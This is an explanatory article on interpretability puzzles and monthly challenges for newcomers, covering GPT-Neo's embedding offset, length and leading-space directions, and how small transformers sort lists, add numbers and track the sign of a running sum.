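# Interpretability puzzles and monthly challenges as training for newcomers

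## What are these exercises, and what do you need to know to try one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers start from the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and try to recover an algorithm that a person can follow, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. In 2023, two researchers, Neel Nanda and Callum McDougall, began posting exercises for newcomers. Nanda wrote short puzzles about real language models. McDougall, who wrote the interpretability exercises for the ARENA course, set monthly challenges on small networks he trained for them.

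Nanda's *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* (2023) is about GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million weights. The model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. If you treat each list as an arrow, nearly all the arrows point in much the same direction. The exercise is to decide whether that is surprising and explain why it happens.

For the August 2023 challenge, McDougall trained a two-layer network to output, at each position in a string, the first character that has appeared only once so far. The solver is given the trained network and has to work out how it does this.

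A puzzle is a question about one feature of a model that was built for other reasons, and you may be able to answer it with an hour's thought. In a challenge, you try to work out how a whole model works, and you need to write code to get far.

### The parts of a transformer

Both kinds of exercise use transformers, the design behind most current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the way of describing transformers that solvers mostly follow, and one of its examples can illustrate all the parts. When a model is given the three words "keep this in", a likely next word is "mind". The numbers below are invented, and the vectors (lists of numbers) have only two entries. Vectors in a small real model have hundreds of entries, and those in a large one have tens of thousands. The example also leaves out the vectors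 that mark each word's position, and layer normalisation, a rescaling that happens before each layer.

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000. Here "keep", "this" and "in" are one token each. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector it learned in training. Say "keep" has the embedding (2, 0), "this" has (0, 1) and "in" has (1, −1).

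The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, divided by the lengths of both vectors. It depends only on direction, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For "keep" and "this" it is 0, since the vectors are at a right angle. For "keep" and "in" it is 2 ÷ (2 × 1.41), or 0.71, and for "this" and "in" it is −0.71. In GPT-Neo the average over pairs of tokens is above 0.9, which is the oddity behind Nanda's first puzzle.

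The residual stream is a vector at each position that starts as the embedding. Each later layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any stage the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Much of what a solver does depends on separating that sum into its parts.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. In GPT-style models they move it forwards only, so that the position of "in" can receive something from "keep", "this" and itself. For each position the head computes a vector called a query, and for each position it could draw on, a vector called a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. Suppose that in this head the keys happen to equal the embeddings and that the query at "in" is (2, 1). The scores are then:

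- for "keep", 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4
- for "this", 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
- for "in" itself, 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. "Keep" gets 91 per cent of the attention and the other two get about 4.5 per cent each.

The attention determines where the head gets information, and a separate calculation determines what it copies from there. The head multiplies the vector at each source token by another set of weights, averages the results in proportion to the attention, and adds that average to the stream at "in". In this example, the head multiplies the first entry of a vector by 1.6 and puts the result in second place, so (2, 0) becomes (0, 3.2). The head's output, averaged over the three tokens, is about (0, 3).

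Elhage and colleagues showed that each half of the work depends on a single matrix. The attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit. The copying depends only on W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, where W_V takes a value from the source and W_O writes it to the destination. A solver can study the two circuits separately, but their separation can also cause errors. The same head that helps complete "keep this in mind" might also help complete "keep this at bay". Its OV circuit acts only on the vector for "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, whether the current word is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the heads of one-layer models.

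The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer comes after the attention heads. It works on each position separately and is non-linear, which means its neurons respond to some inputs and stay at or near zero for others. Suppose the layer has a single neuron. It computes a quarter of the stream's second entry, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds the result to the first entry. After attention, the stream at "in" is (1, −1) + (0, 3) = (1, 2), so the neuron's value is 0.5 and the stream becomes (1.5, 2). Interpretability researchers have found MLP layers much harder to understand than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their paper partly for that reason, and McDougall's August network has none.

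The unembedding comes last and holds one vector for every possible output. The dot product of that vector with the final stream is the output's logit, or raw score. If the vector for "mind" is (2, 1) and the one for "bay" is (−1, 1), their logits are 5 and 0.5. A second softmax converts logits into probabilities, and the gap of 4.5 makes "mind" about 90 times as likely as "bay". In a challenge, the possible outputs are answers to the task, such as a character, instead of next words.

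### Two ways to find out which part did the work

Because the final stream is a sum and the logit is a dot product with it, the logit splits exactly into one amount per component. (Layer normalisation makes the split approximate in most real models.) This is logit attribution, and for "keep this in" it gives:

| Component | Added to the stream at "in" | Share of the "mind" logit | Share of the "bay" logit |
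|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "in" | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 |
| Attention head | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| MLP layer | (0.5, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | (1.5, 2) | 5 | 0.5 |

The embedding of "in" supplies 3 of the 4.5 points by which "mind" leads "bay", and the MLP layer supplies the rest. The attention head accounts for most of the logit for "mind", but it adds just as much to "bay", so looking only at the column for "mind" would wrongly suggest that the head is responsible for the answer. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda recommends working with such differences, between the right answer and a plausible wrong one, because everything that favours both equally cancels out.

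In ablation, a more drastic method, the solver deletes a component's output, runs the rest of the model and sees what changes. Without the head's (0, 3), the stream at "in" stays at (1, −1). The neuron's input is now negative, so the MLP layer adds nothing either, and the logit for "mind" falls from 5 to 1. This drop of 4 is larger than the 3 that logit attribution assigned to the head, because attribution counts only what a component adds directly. The head contributed the other point through the MLP layer.

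Deleting a component can mean three things. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, and random ablation (or resampling) replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Nanda calls zero ablation "arguably unprincipled". If a value inside a model always lies between 100 and 102, later layers may depend on its being about 100, and setting it to zero can severely disrupt the model without showing the solver what the variation between 100 and 102 does. The average is usually a safer substitute, though it too can be a value that the model never produces in normal use. Ablation can also understate how much a head matters. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, ablating certain heads causes later ones to take over part of their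 job.

### Where the two series came from

Nanda wrote the puzzles for the scholars he supervises at MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he describes such programmes as typically several months of full-time work towards a paper, plus a weekly check-in with someone more experienced. His scholars got the first puzzle in their first or second week. When a reader asked how long it had taken them, he answered "maybe an hour?" and said he expected it had varied a lot. He had picked these scholars for a research programme, so a complete outsider may well need longer.

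You need very little background to try the puzzles. For the first one, Nanda thought you only needed to know that a language model is a stack of matrix multiplications and non-linearities, that a lookup table turns tokens into vectors, and that in GPT-Neo these vectors have very high cosine similarity. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, which is about what else the embeddings contain, requires no knowledge of interpretability or language models, though its last part is a practical task with a notebook of code. Nanda published the answer to the first puzzle in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that nobody would read it by accident.

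McDougall's series, *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, accompanied the first chapter of ARENA, and he intended it for people who had done those exercises or something equivalent. He said it was meant to give them practice with the standard tools, and he took the general idea from earlier challenges by Stephen Casper. Besides the vocabulary above, solvers therefore need to be able to program in Python and use a library such as TransformerLens, which Nanda created for inspecting and editing the values inside a transformer. They usually had a month to try each problem before a worked solution was published along with the next one.

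ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches engineering skills for AI safety. Its seventh run was in January and February 2026, and anyone can work through its materials alone for free. According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), the chapter on transformer interpretability still included the monthly problems in August 2026. By then David Bau's research group had started its own series, acknowledging McDougall's as the inspiration. Despite their name, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are challenges in McDougall's sense, because each is a small trained network whose algorithm the solver has to recover.

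### Why practise on toy tasks?

Nanda had argued for this kind of practice before McDougall set his first challenge, calling it "interpretability on easy mode". A language model has to learn everything about language at once, whereas a tiny network trained on an algorithmic task, such as sorting a list, normally has to learn only that task. The person studying it also knows exactly what the data look like and what the best solution would be, so they have something to check an explanation against. Nanda thought this was useful for beginners who need to build intuitions and for researchers who want to test a new method on a case they already understand.

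You can know the right answer to a task without knowing which algorithm the network uses to compute it. For example, Nanda reverse-engineered the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network converted the numbers into sine and cosine waves, combined them using trigonometric identities, and converted the result back into a number. Nanda knew the correct outputs, but he had not expected anything like this algorithm.

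Overall, he found algorithmic problems less exciting as research than several other kinds he was proposing at the time, but he recommended them as a place to start and practise. He made an exception for toy networks designed to isolate a confusing behaviour of larger models, which he thought were hard to build but potentially very exciting. He guessed that some of the habits of mind from modular addition would carry over to other problems, though none of the trigonometry would.

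Nanda's most practical tip is to ask how you would set the weights yourself before opening the network up. This is quite unlike writing an ordinary program. To report whether the letter "x" has occurred yet in a string, a programmer would write a loop that checks one letter after another. A transformer handles the earlier positions in parallel and needs only one attention head for this task. The key for "x" can score far higher than any other letter's, so that any "x" in the string takes nearly all the attention. The OV circuit then turns "x" into a higher logit for "yes" and every other letter into a higher logit for "no". A solver who has sketched something like this knows which head to look for and what its attention should look like. Nanda warns that the sketch will probably be wrong in some important way, as his own was for modular addition, and advises using it to find out where.

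## What do Nanda's two puzzles ask, and what are the answers?

Nanda planned to post about one puzzle a week, but the series appears to have stopped after two. Both are about token embeddings.

### Puzzle 1: why do GPT-Neo's embeddings all point the same way?

For *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, Nanda picked 5,000 tokens at random from GPT-Neo's vocabulary and plotted the cosine similarity of every pair. The puzzle is to explain why the average was above 0.9. In a bonus question he adds that the average for GPT-2 Small is closer to 0.3, and asks what you can infer from the difference.

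An average cosine similarity above 0.9 should be surprising, because two random vectors with 768 entries, the size of these embeddings, are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.04, so 0.9 is about 25 standard deviations above that average. The answer comes next, so readers who want to try the puzzle first may want to stop here.

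The answer is that every embedding contains the same large vector. If the embeddings pointed in all directions, their average would be close to zero. In GPT-Neo, the average is nearly as long as the embeddings, and a typical embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with that average.

To see how this produces the histogram, call the mean vector **m** and write the embedding of token *i* as **m** + **d**ᵢ, where **d**ᵢ is whatever sets that token apart. The dot product of two embeddings is

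(**m** + **d**ᵢ) · (**m** + **d**ⱼ) = **m** · **m** + **m** · **d**ᵢ + **m** · **d**ⱼ + **d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ

If the deviations are nearly at right angles to **m** and to each other, the last three terms are close to zero and only **m** · **m** is left. Dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings gives

cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ) ≈ |**m**|² / (|**e**ᵢ| |**e**ⱼ|) ≈ cos(**e**ᵢ, **m**) × cos(**e**ⱼ, **m**)

If each factor is 0.95, the result is 0.90. The assumption is weaker than it looks, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The last three terms therefore cancel over all pairs, including each token paired with itself, even if some tokens are very similar.

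Nanda already knew the answer because Aryaman Arora had told him that the average similarity was 0.96 in GPT-Neo and 0.225 in GPT-2 Small. Nanda asked whether he was sure, said only a massive constant offset could explain it, and then checked. The embeddings had an average length of 11.4, and their mean had a length of 11. The formula gives (11 ÷ 11.4)², or 0.93, which matches the average similarity he measured. When he subtracted the mean from every embedding, the average similarity fell to 0.0024.

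By Pythagoras, the part that distinguishes one token from another is only about 3 units long, while the part all tokens share is 11 units long. Arora had noticed an odd consequence of this when you feed a token's embedding straight to the unembedding. In GPT-2, the top output is nearly always that same token, but in GPT-Neo it is always the token with the longest vector, because the angles are too similar to affect the result.

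The centred embeddings still have structure, however. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.18, about six times what random vectors would give. Positive and negative similarities cancel in the ordinary average, but some tokens are much more alike than others. The second puzzle is about this remaining structure.

Nanda wanted solvers to learn to check that their zero point is meaningful. Cosine similarity measures an angle as seen from the origin. Seen from Sydney, London and Paris lie in almost the same direction, but from Brussels they lie in quite different ones. The zero vector is not a natural reference point in a language model, which is also why Nanda distrusts zero ablation. He usually subtracts the mean before computing cosine similarity, but not as a universal rule.

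The same formula partly answers the bonus question. An average of 0.3 means that GPT-2 Small's embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with their mean, so GPT-2 also has an offset, though a smaller one. GPT-J, a larger relative of GPT-Neo, has an offset too. MW and JB report in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* that its mean embedding is 1.72 from the origin and most tokens are about 1 from the mean. These distances give an average similarity between tokens of about 0.75.

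In the comments, one reader guessed that the two models might differ in whether they normalise before or after each layer, but both do it before. Another suspected layer normalisation and thought it was probably better to move on to plots with "more than ~1 bit of info". A third worked out that adding a constant to every embedding would produce the effect and that later layers could mostly cancel it, but could not say why GPT-2 was different. The comment that Nanda called the first correct answer started from the equation king − man + woman = queen, which holds wherever you put the origin. The commenter concluded that embeddings lie in an affine space, which is a vector space without a designated zero.

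### Where does the offset come from?

Nanda said he had no great explanation for why the offset exists or why models differ so much. He guessed that the offset helps control the scale of layer normalisation, since a large constant would keep the residual stream about the same size for every token. Otherwise, he saw the offset as more or less a free variable, because later layers can learn constants to compensate for it.

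The crowding of embeddings now has a better explanation. Language researchers had described it since 2019, and by 2021 they had traced it to a shared shift away from the origin, according to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026). *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) then traced the shift to Adam, the optimiser that most developers use to train language models.

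Their argument applies to models that use the same vectors as embeddings and unembeddings, as GPT-Neo and GPT-2 do. At each step, training pushes the correct token's vector towards the final stream vector and pushes every other token's vector away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the correct token had a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones had 0.3 and 0.2. The pushes are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, which add up to zero, so the mean doesn't move. Adam breaks this balance by rescaling each push according to how large that token's pushes have usually been, which amplifies the pushes on rare tokens. If the last token is rare and Adam multiplies its push by four, the total becomes 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the mean drifts.

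Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models of GPT-2's design with 125 million weights and compared the length of the mean embedding with the average length of an embedding. The ratio was 0.67 after 5 billion tokens of text, 0.75 after 10 billion and 0.82 after 20 billion, compared with 0.96 in GPT-Neo. When they made all tokens share one scaling factor, the ratio never rose above 0.03. The models without the offset predicted text about as well, and slightly better given plenty of data, so a model probably doesn't need the offset for layer normalisation or anything else. The experiments did not include GPT-Neo or GPT-2, so it is still unclear why one ended up with a much larger offset than the other.

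The training objective doesn't move the mean back towards zero either. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that subtracting one vector from every unembedding lowers all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. But an offset can make logits so large that rounding errors destabilise training. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the mean after every training step. The offset also makes cosine similarity a worse measure of meaning. In the 20-billion-token models, the cosine similarity of two words' embeddings had a correlation of only 0.05 with standard ratings of how alike the words are, compared with 0.57 in the models trained without the shift.

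### Puzzle 2: what else is in the embeddings?

*Mech Interp Puzzle 2* starts from word2vec, a 2013 method for learning a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. These vectors turned out to support arithmetic. Suppose one direction stands for gender and another for royalty, so that "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (−1, 0), "king" is (1, 1) and "queen" is (−1, 1). Then king − man + woman is (1, 1) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1), which is "queen". This still works if all four vectors share an added offset, because subtracting "man" removes the offset and adding "woman" restores it.

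Nanda found that the embeddings of a modern language model have some of this structure too. He took countries and capitals whose names are single tokens, and averaged the difference between each country's embedding and its capital's. This average direction explained 18.58 per cent of the variance in the differences for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25 per cent for a random direction. Equivalently, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.43 to the average direction has about 18.5 per cent of its squared length along it.

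That is far more than chance, but Nanda notes that true word2vec structure should come closer to 100 per cent. He also measured only the direction of each difference, but the lengths must match too for the arithmetic to work. His intuition was that direction is what matters in a model for a yes-or-no property. Such relations are also hard to search for, because most interesting names are several tokens long.

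He borrowed the example from work that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick later published as *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2024). They found that late MLP layers in GPT-2 Medium output a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when added to it. This arithmetic happens after the embeddings have passed through many layers.

One reason for the low figure may be that a vector for "Paris" holds much more than the fact that it is a capital. Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested this on Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), using the model's internal activity for each word instead of its embeddings. Arithmetic on the raw vectors found the right capital about half the time. They then filtered the vectors using the weights of attention heads that copy whole-word meanings, and accuracy rose to about what the model achieves when prompted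 with the same task. For word forms, such as code − coding = dance − dancing, a filter made from heads that copy text literally raised accuracy from about 30 per cent to about 80. So the parallelograms for meaning and spelling were in separate parts of the space, and each made the other harder to detect in the raw vectors.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the parallelograms from a simple model of language. Each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and each attribute multiplies the word's chance of appearing near any given neighbour by its own factor. "King" and "queen" differ only in the female attribute, as do "man" and "woman", so for any neighbour, such as "beard", the ratio of its frequency near "king" to its frequency near "queen" is the same as the ratio for "man" and "woman". Logarithms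 turn the multiplied factors into sums, so the analogy holds exactly in embeddings built from the logarithms.

Real text is messier than the theory assumes, but on Wikipedia, embeddings built from logarithms did beat those built from the raw ratios, as predicted. The theory also explains why analogies survive if you delete every co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the text. The gender direction depends on how all the other words are distributed. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) found an exact solution for the training process of a close relative of word2vec. The model learns its directions one at a time, with broad topics among the strongest. Both results are about models that learn only which words occur together. A transformer's embeddings have other functions,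 and the questions in Nanda's puzzle are mostly about those.

### The three questions

Nanda found that a simple linear regression could recover the number of characters in a token from its embedding, once he had left out oddities such as a token made of 512 spaces. Going from three characters to four means adding the same vector as going from four to five. He also found a strong direction for whether a token begins with a space. He then asked:

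- **2.1** Why would a model care about the number of characters, and why is it useful to store it as a single linear direction?
- **2.2** Why is "begins with a space" an incredibly important feature?
- **2.3** What other features can you find?

Nanda posted no answers, but his readers suggested some. Question 2.2 is the easiest if you know how GPT-style models split text. A space belongs to the token after it, so " on" and "on" are separate entries in the vocabulary. After finishing a word, a model must usually predict a token that begins with a space, or the words will run together. Nearly every prediction therefore depends on the leading-space feature. The feature also matters for reading, since "on" without a space is often the end of a longer word rather than the preposition. One reader added that the two versions of a word should otherwise have similar embeddings, so a single direction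 for the space is a convenient way to tell them apart.

For question 2.1, readers thought of text where layout matters, such as code with an 80-character line limit, tables aligned with spaces, ASCII art and crosswords. In all of these, a model needs the length of a stretch of text, which is the sum of the lengths of its tokens. If length is a direction, the model can get this sum by adding the vectors. If each length had an unrelated vector, the model would need something like a lookup table that pairs hundreds of running totals with ten or so token lengths. But the reader who made this argument noted that attention heads first have to move the lengths between positions, and they can carry only limited information. If that limit were the tighter constraint, separate vectors might be the better choice.

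For question 2.3, Nanda's notebook has one template each for numerical features, categories and relationships, and he suggests looking for first names, words that are common in German, or the depth of indentation in code. MW and JB found directions in GPT-J for many such features: which letters a token contains, its first letter, its length, and whether it has capitals or a leading space. They predicted each token's first letter by choosing whichever of 26 directions best matched its embedding. This was right for 98.7 per cent of tokens, slightly more than GPT-J got right when prompted for the letter.

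### Does a model use the length direction?

Finding a feature in an embedding does not show that the model uses it. Eric Michaud, a physics PhD student at MIT, reported a test of this in a comment on the puzzle. Pythia-70M, a very small language model, can continue text with lines of a fixed width and predict a line break at about the right place. Michaud expected the model to rely partly on the length direction, but removing that direction from the embeddings hardly changed the line breaks, and adding more of it made no significant difference either. Nanda was surprised, because in the model he was studying, interventions on the direction had a large effect on ending lines after 80 characters. Both wondered whether there might be several length directions.

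If ablating a feature barely changes a model's output, that is only weak evidence that the feature is unused. When MW and JB removed the direction for a token's first letter, GPT-J still named the letter correctly about 94.5 per cent of the time, down from 96.7 per cent. Removal sets the match with the correct letter's direction to zero, but for most tokens the matches with the other 25 are negative, so zero is still the highest. As in the first puzzle, zero does not mean "no information". Half of GPT-J's wrong answers were the token's second letter, which suggests that the direction does play some part.

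*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the fullest account of line-breaking. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. A linear probe could read the running count from the model's early layers almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). The counts lie on a twisting curve through about six dimensions rather than a straight line, which someone following Nanda's notebook might miss if they stopped at the probe and reported a "characters so far" direction. In the embeddings, the lengths of single tokens lie roughly on a circle with an extra ripple.

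The curve lets an attention head detect when the count is close to the line width. The head can rotate one set of positions against the other so that, for instance, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50, and its attention score then peaks when five characters remain. If the count and the width were both positions along a straight line, the head could only multiply them together, and the product would keep rising with no peak where the two nearly match. Haiku has several such heads, tuned to different distances, because a single head would give much the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The curve also makes it possible to keep 150 counts apart without making some of the vectors enormous.

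Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this structure. Removing the subspace that contains the curve substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. When they replaced the part that encoded the current count with the average for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

Their findings may explain why Michaud saw so little effect. Haiku's first-layer heads estimate the count mostly by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average token length. They then correct for tokens longer or shorter than average. If Pythia-70M counts similarly, removing the length direction would affect only this correction. If its token lengths also lie on a curve, then removing that direction would affect only part of the correction. This is a guess, because Gurnee and colleagues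 did not examine Pythia-70M.

There may also have been little skill to disrupt. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a reproduction with freely available models, Pythia-160M correctly predicted only 36 per cent of line breaks in text with 150-character lines, and Pythia-410M predicted 64 per cent. The GPT-2 models predicted 12 to 20 per cent, though the largest is several times the size of Pythia-410M, so the training data probably matter more than size. T-Tech again found curves instead of a single counter in the models that did well, but its probes show only where the information is, not whether the model uses it.

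Gurnee and colleagues first probed for quantities they expected to find, and made little progress. They were looking for the wrong ones, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model represents separately. They found the right ones only after using a method that splits the model's activity into features without such guesses.

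## What did the monthly challenges ask, and how were the models solved?

McDougall set six challenges between July 2023 and January 2024. The examples in this table are much shorter than the networks' real inputs.

| Month | Task | Example | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Say whether a sequence is a palindrome | 3 1 1 3 → yes | 2 layers of 2 heads |
| August | Name the first letter that has occurred only once so far | abacb → a, a, b, b, c | 2 layers of 3 heads, no MLP |
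| September | Add two numbers | 47 + 38 → 85 | 2 layers of 3 heads, no MLP |
| October | Sort a list | 7, 5, 12, 3 → 3, 5, 7, 12 | 1 layer of 2 heads, no MLP |
| November | Give the sign of the running sum | 0, 1, −3 → zero, positive, negative | 1 layer with 1 head and an MLP layer |
| January 2024 | Find how far a Caesar cipher has shifted a text | wkh fdw ("the cat") → 3 | 2 layers of 2 heads, no MLP |

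McDougall posted solutions to the first five challenges and credited the best submissions. Four of those solutions follow, starting with the simplest, so readers who would rather try a network first may want to stop here.

### November: the sign of a running sum

A programmer would keep a running total. The November network's only attention head gives equal attention to every number so far, which means it computes their average. An average is the sum divided by a positive number, so the two always have the same sign:

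| Number | 0 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average so far | 0 | 0.5 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Right answer | zero | positive | negative | zero | positive | positive |

The head can't compute the sum itself because its attention weights always add up to one. For example, its output is the same after 1, 1, 2 as after 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2.

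The OV circuit turns each number *s* into *s* times a fixed vector **u**, so the head adds the average times **u** to the residual stream. The unembedding vector for "positive" points roughly along **u**, and the one for "negative" points roughly the opposite way. Without its MLP layer, the network still gives the right answer more than half the time. Most of its mistakes are at averages close to zero, where it usually predicts "zero".

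To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "positive" is 4 times the average, the logit for "negative" is −4 times the average, and the logit for "zero" is always 1. At the second position in the table, the average is 0.5, so "positive" has the highest logit, 2. At the fifth position the sum is again 1, but the average is only 0.2, so the logit for "positive" is 0.8, which is lower than the logit for "zero". The problem gets worse in longer sequences, because the same sum is spread over more numbers.

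The MLP layer corrects this. Four of its neurons activate when the average is positive, raising the logit for "positive" and lowering the one for "negative". Two others do the reverse when the average is negative.

The task doesn't need an MLP layer. If the multiplier in the example were 100 instead of 4, an average of 0.2 would give "positive" a logit of 20, while an average of exactly zero would still give "zero" the highest logit. Even the smallest possible average above zero, which is 0.02 for a sequence of up to 50 whole numbers, would give "positive" a logit of 2.

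McDougall had not expected this and learned it from the best submission, Dan Wilhelm's *How a Transformer Computes the Cumulative Sum Sign*. Wilhelm removed the MLP layer from the trained network and rewired the rest by hand, keeping its accuracy at 100 per cent. McDougall noted that the loss went up. Loss is the error score that training minimises, and it also penalises low-confidence correct answers. In the example, logits of 0, 1 and 0 give "zero" a probability of only 58 per cent. But Wilhelm also designed an attention-only circuit with just 38 weights that had a lower loss than McDougall's network.

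### October: sorting a list

The October network receives a shuffled list, a separator and then the sorted list, as in 7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3, 5, 7, 12. At the separator it has to output the smallest number, and at each number after that, the next number in the sorted list.

The QK circuit makes each number attend to the smallest number larger than itself. In the second half of the example, the separator attends to 3, 3 attends to 5, 5 attends to 7, and 7 attends to 12. The OV circuit then copies the attended number. The numbers already sorted don't interfere, because none of them is larger than the current one.

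That is nearly the whole algorithm, but the attention is often wrong when three numbers are close together. If a list contains 20, 21 and 22, then 20 may attend more to 22 than to 21. The network still outputs 21, and Vlad K explained how in the submission McDougall judged the best of a record number that month. Attending to a number raises its logit a lot, but it also raises the logits of numbers slightly below it and lowers those of numbers slightly above it.

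With invented numbers, suppose 45 per cent of the attention goes to 21 and 55 per cent to 22:

| Number attended to | Attention | Effect on the logit for 21 | Effect on the logit for 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.45 | +10 | −4 |
| 22 | 0.55 | +4 | +10 |
| Weighted total | | 6.7 | 3.7 |

Here the network outputs 21 by a wide margin, and it would do so until 22 had more than 70 per cent of the attention. A solver who looked only at the attention pattern would wrongly expect a mistake. The network does make mistakes on lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers, which were rare in training because McDougall had drawn the lists at random.

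The two heads also divide the numbers between them. One covers roughly 28 to 37, and the other covers most of the rest.

### Why do the sorting heads divide the numbers?

*Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that a one-head version of the October network reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 100 training steps, so a single head is enough to sort. The same two researchers then studied how the division arises in a longer paper, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025). They trained new copies of the network on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50 and examined the circuits during training.

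Their two-head network also learned to sort within about 100 steps. At first the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers, and only later copied separate ones. As the ranges separated, the network became simpler according to the local learning coefficient, which estimates how much the weights can change before the network does noticeably worse. The more they can change, the simpler the solution. The heads still divided the numbers without weight decay, though less cleanly. Weight decay is a common training technique that steadily shrinks the weights, and researchers think it encourages simple solutions.

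The network divides the numbers into more, shorter ranges when neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists are closer together. Suppose a head's attention score falls by 0.5 for every unit of distance above the current number. If the next two numbers are 5 apart, their scores differ by 2.5, and softmax gives the nearer one about 12 times as much attention. If they are only 2 apart, the ratio is less than 3, and the score would have to fall by 1.25 per unit to bring it back to 12. With weights of a given size, the score can fall that steeply only over a short range, so the network uses more ranges.

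Urdshals and Urdshals varied the average gap more than tenfold, and the slope times the gap stayed roughly constant, as this argument predicts. Longer lists, which pack the numbers closer together, produced more ranges. A vocabulary of about 200 numbers produced as many ranges as before, but longer ones. The researchers didn't change the slopes directly to confirm that the slopes are the cause.

They also measured the weakness that McDougall had noticed. Large jumps between distant ranges were rare in their training data, and each kind made up less than half a per cent of cases. The average loss on these jumps was between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on ordinary steps.

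The heads do not always end up dividing the numbers between them. When the researchers removed many of the widely spaced lists, reducing the average gap from 4.7 to 2.2, the heads at first divided the numbers as before. Then one head gradually took over the whole range, while the other came to attend to the same numbers and lower their logits. McDougall and colleagues had found similar "copy-suppressing" heads in GPT-2, where they seem to make the model less overconfident. In the sorting network, the suppressing head instead made the predictions slightly more confident, since mean-ablating it reduced confidence without changing accuracy. With even less variation in the gaps, one head was almost inactive. Two solvers who trained the same design on slightly different lists could therefore correctly identify different algorithms.

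### September: addition

The September network reads two numbers and writes the digits of their sum from left to right. People usually add from the right because each column may carry a 1 into the next. The network has no such option. When it writes the first digit of 47 + 38, it already needs to know that 7 + 8 carries. If A and B are the two digits in a column, the digit to write is

(A + B + carry from the column to the right) mod 10

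where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit.

To find the carry, a head in the first layer looks at the two digits in the column to the right and attends to whichever comes first in this order:

0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5

The column carries if the digit that comes first is 5 or more. It carries for 7 and 8, where the 8 comes first, but not for 2 and 7, where the 2 comes first.

Going down the list shows why one digit is enough to tell whether two digits add up to 10 or more. A column with a 0 can reach 9 at most, so it never carries. If there is no 0, a column with a 9 always carries, because the other digit is at least 1. With 0 and 9 excluded, a column with a 1 never carries, because the other digit is at most 8. If there is no 1 either, a column with an 8 always carries, because the other digit is at least 2. The same reasoning works for each later pair in the list, until only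 5 + 5 is left, which carries because it makes 10.

This suits an attention head well because the head doesn't have to add anything. Its keys only have to rank the ten digits, and its OV circuit writes "carry" for 5 to 9 and "no carry" for the rest.

The rule fails when a column adds up to 9 and receives a carry. In 147 + 255 = 402, the middle digits are 4 and 5, and because the 4 comes first, there should be no carry under the rule. But 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the middle column, which brings its total to 10, so it carries too. McDougall left such repeated carries out of his summary. He gave Cary Jin an honourable mention for the best explanation of how the network decides when to carry.

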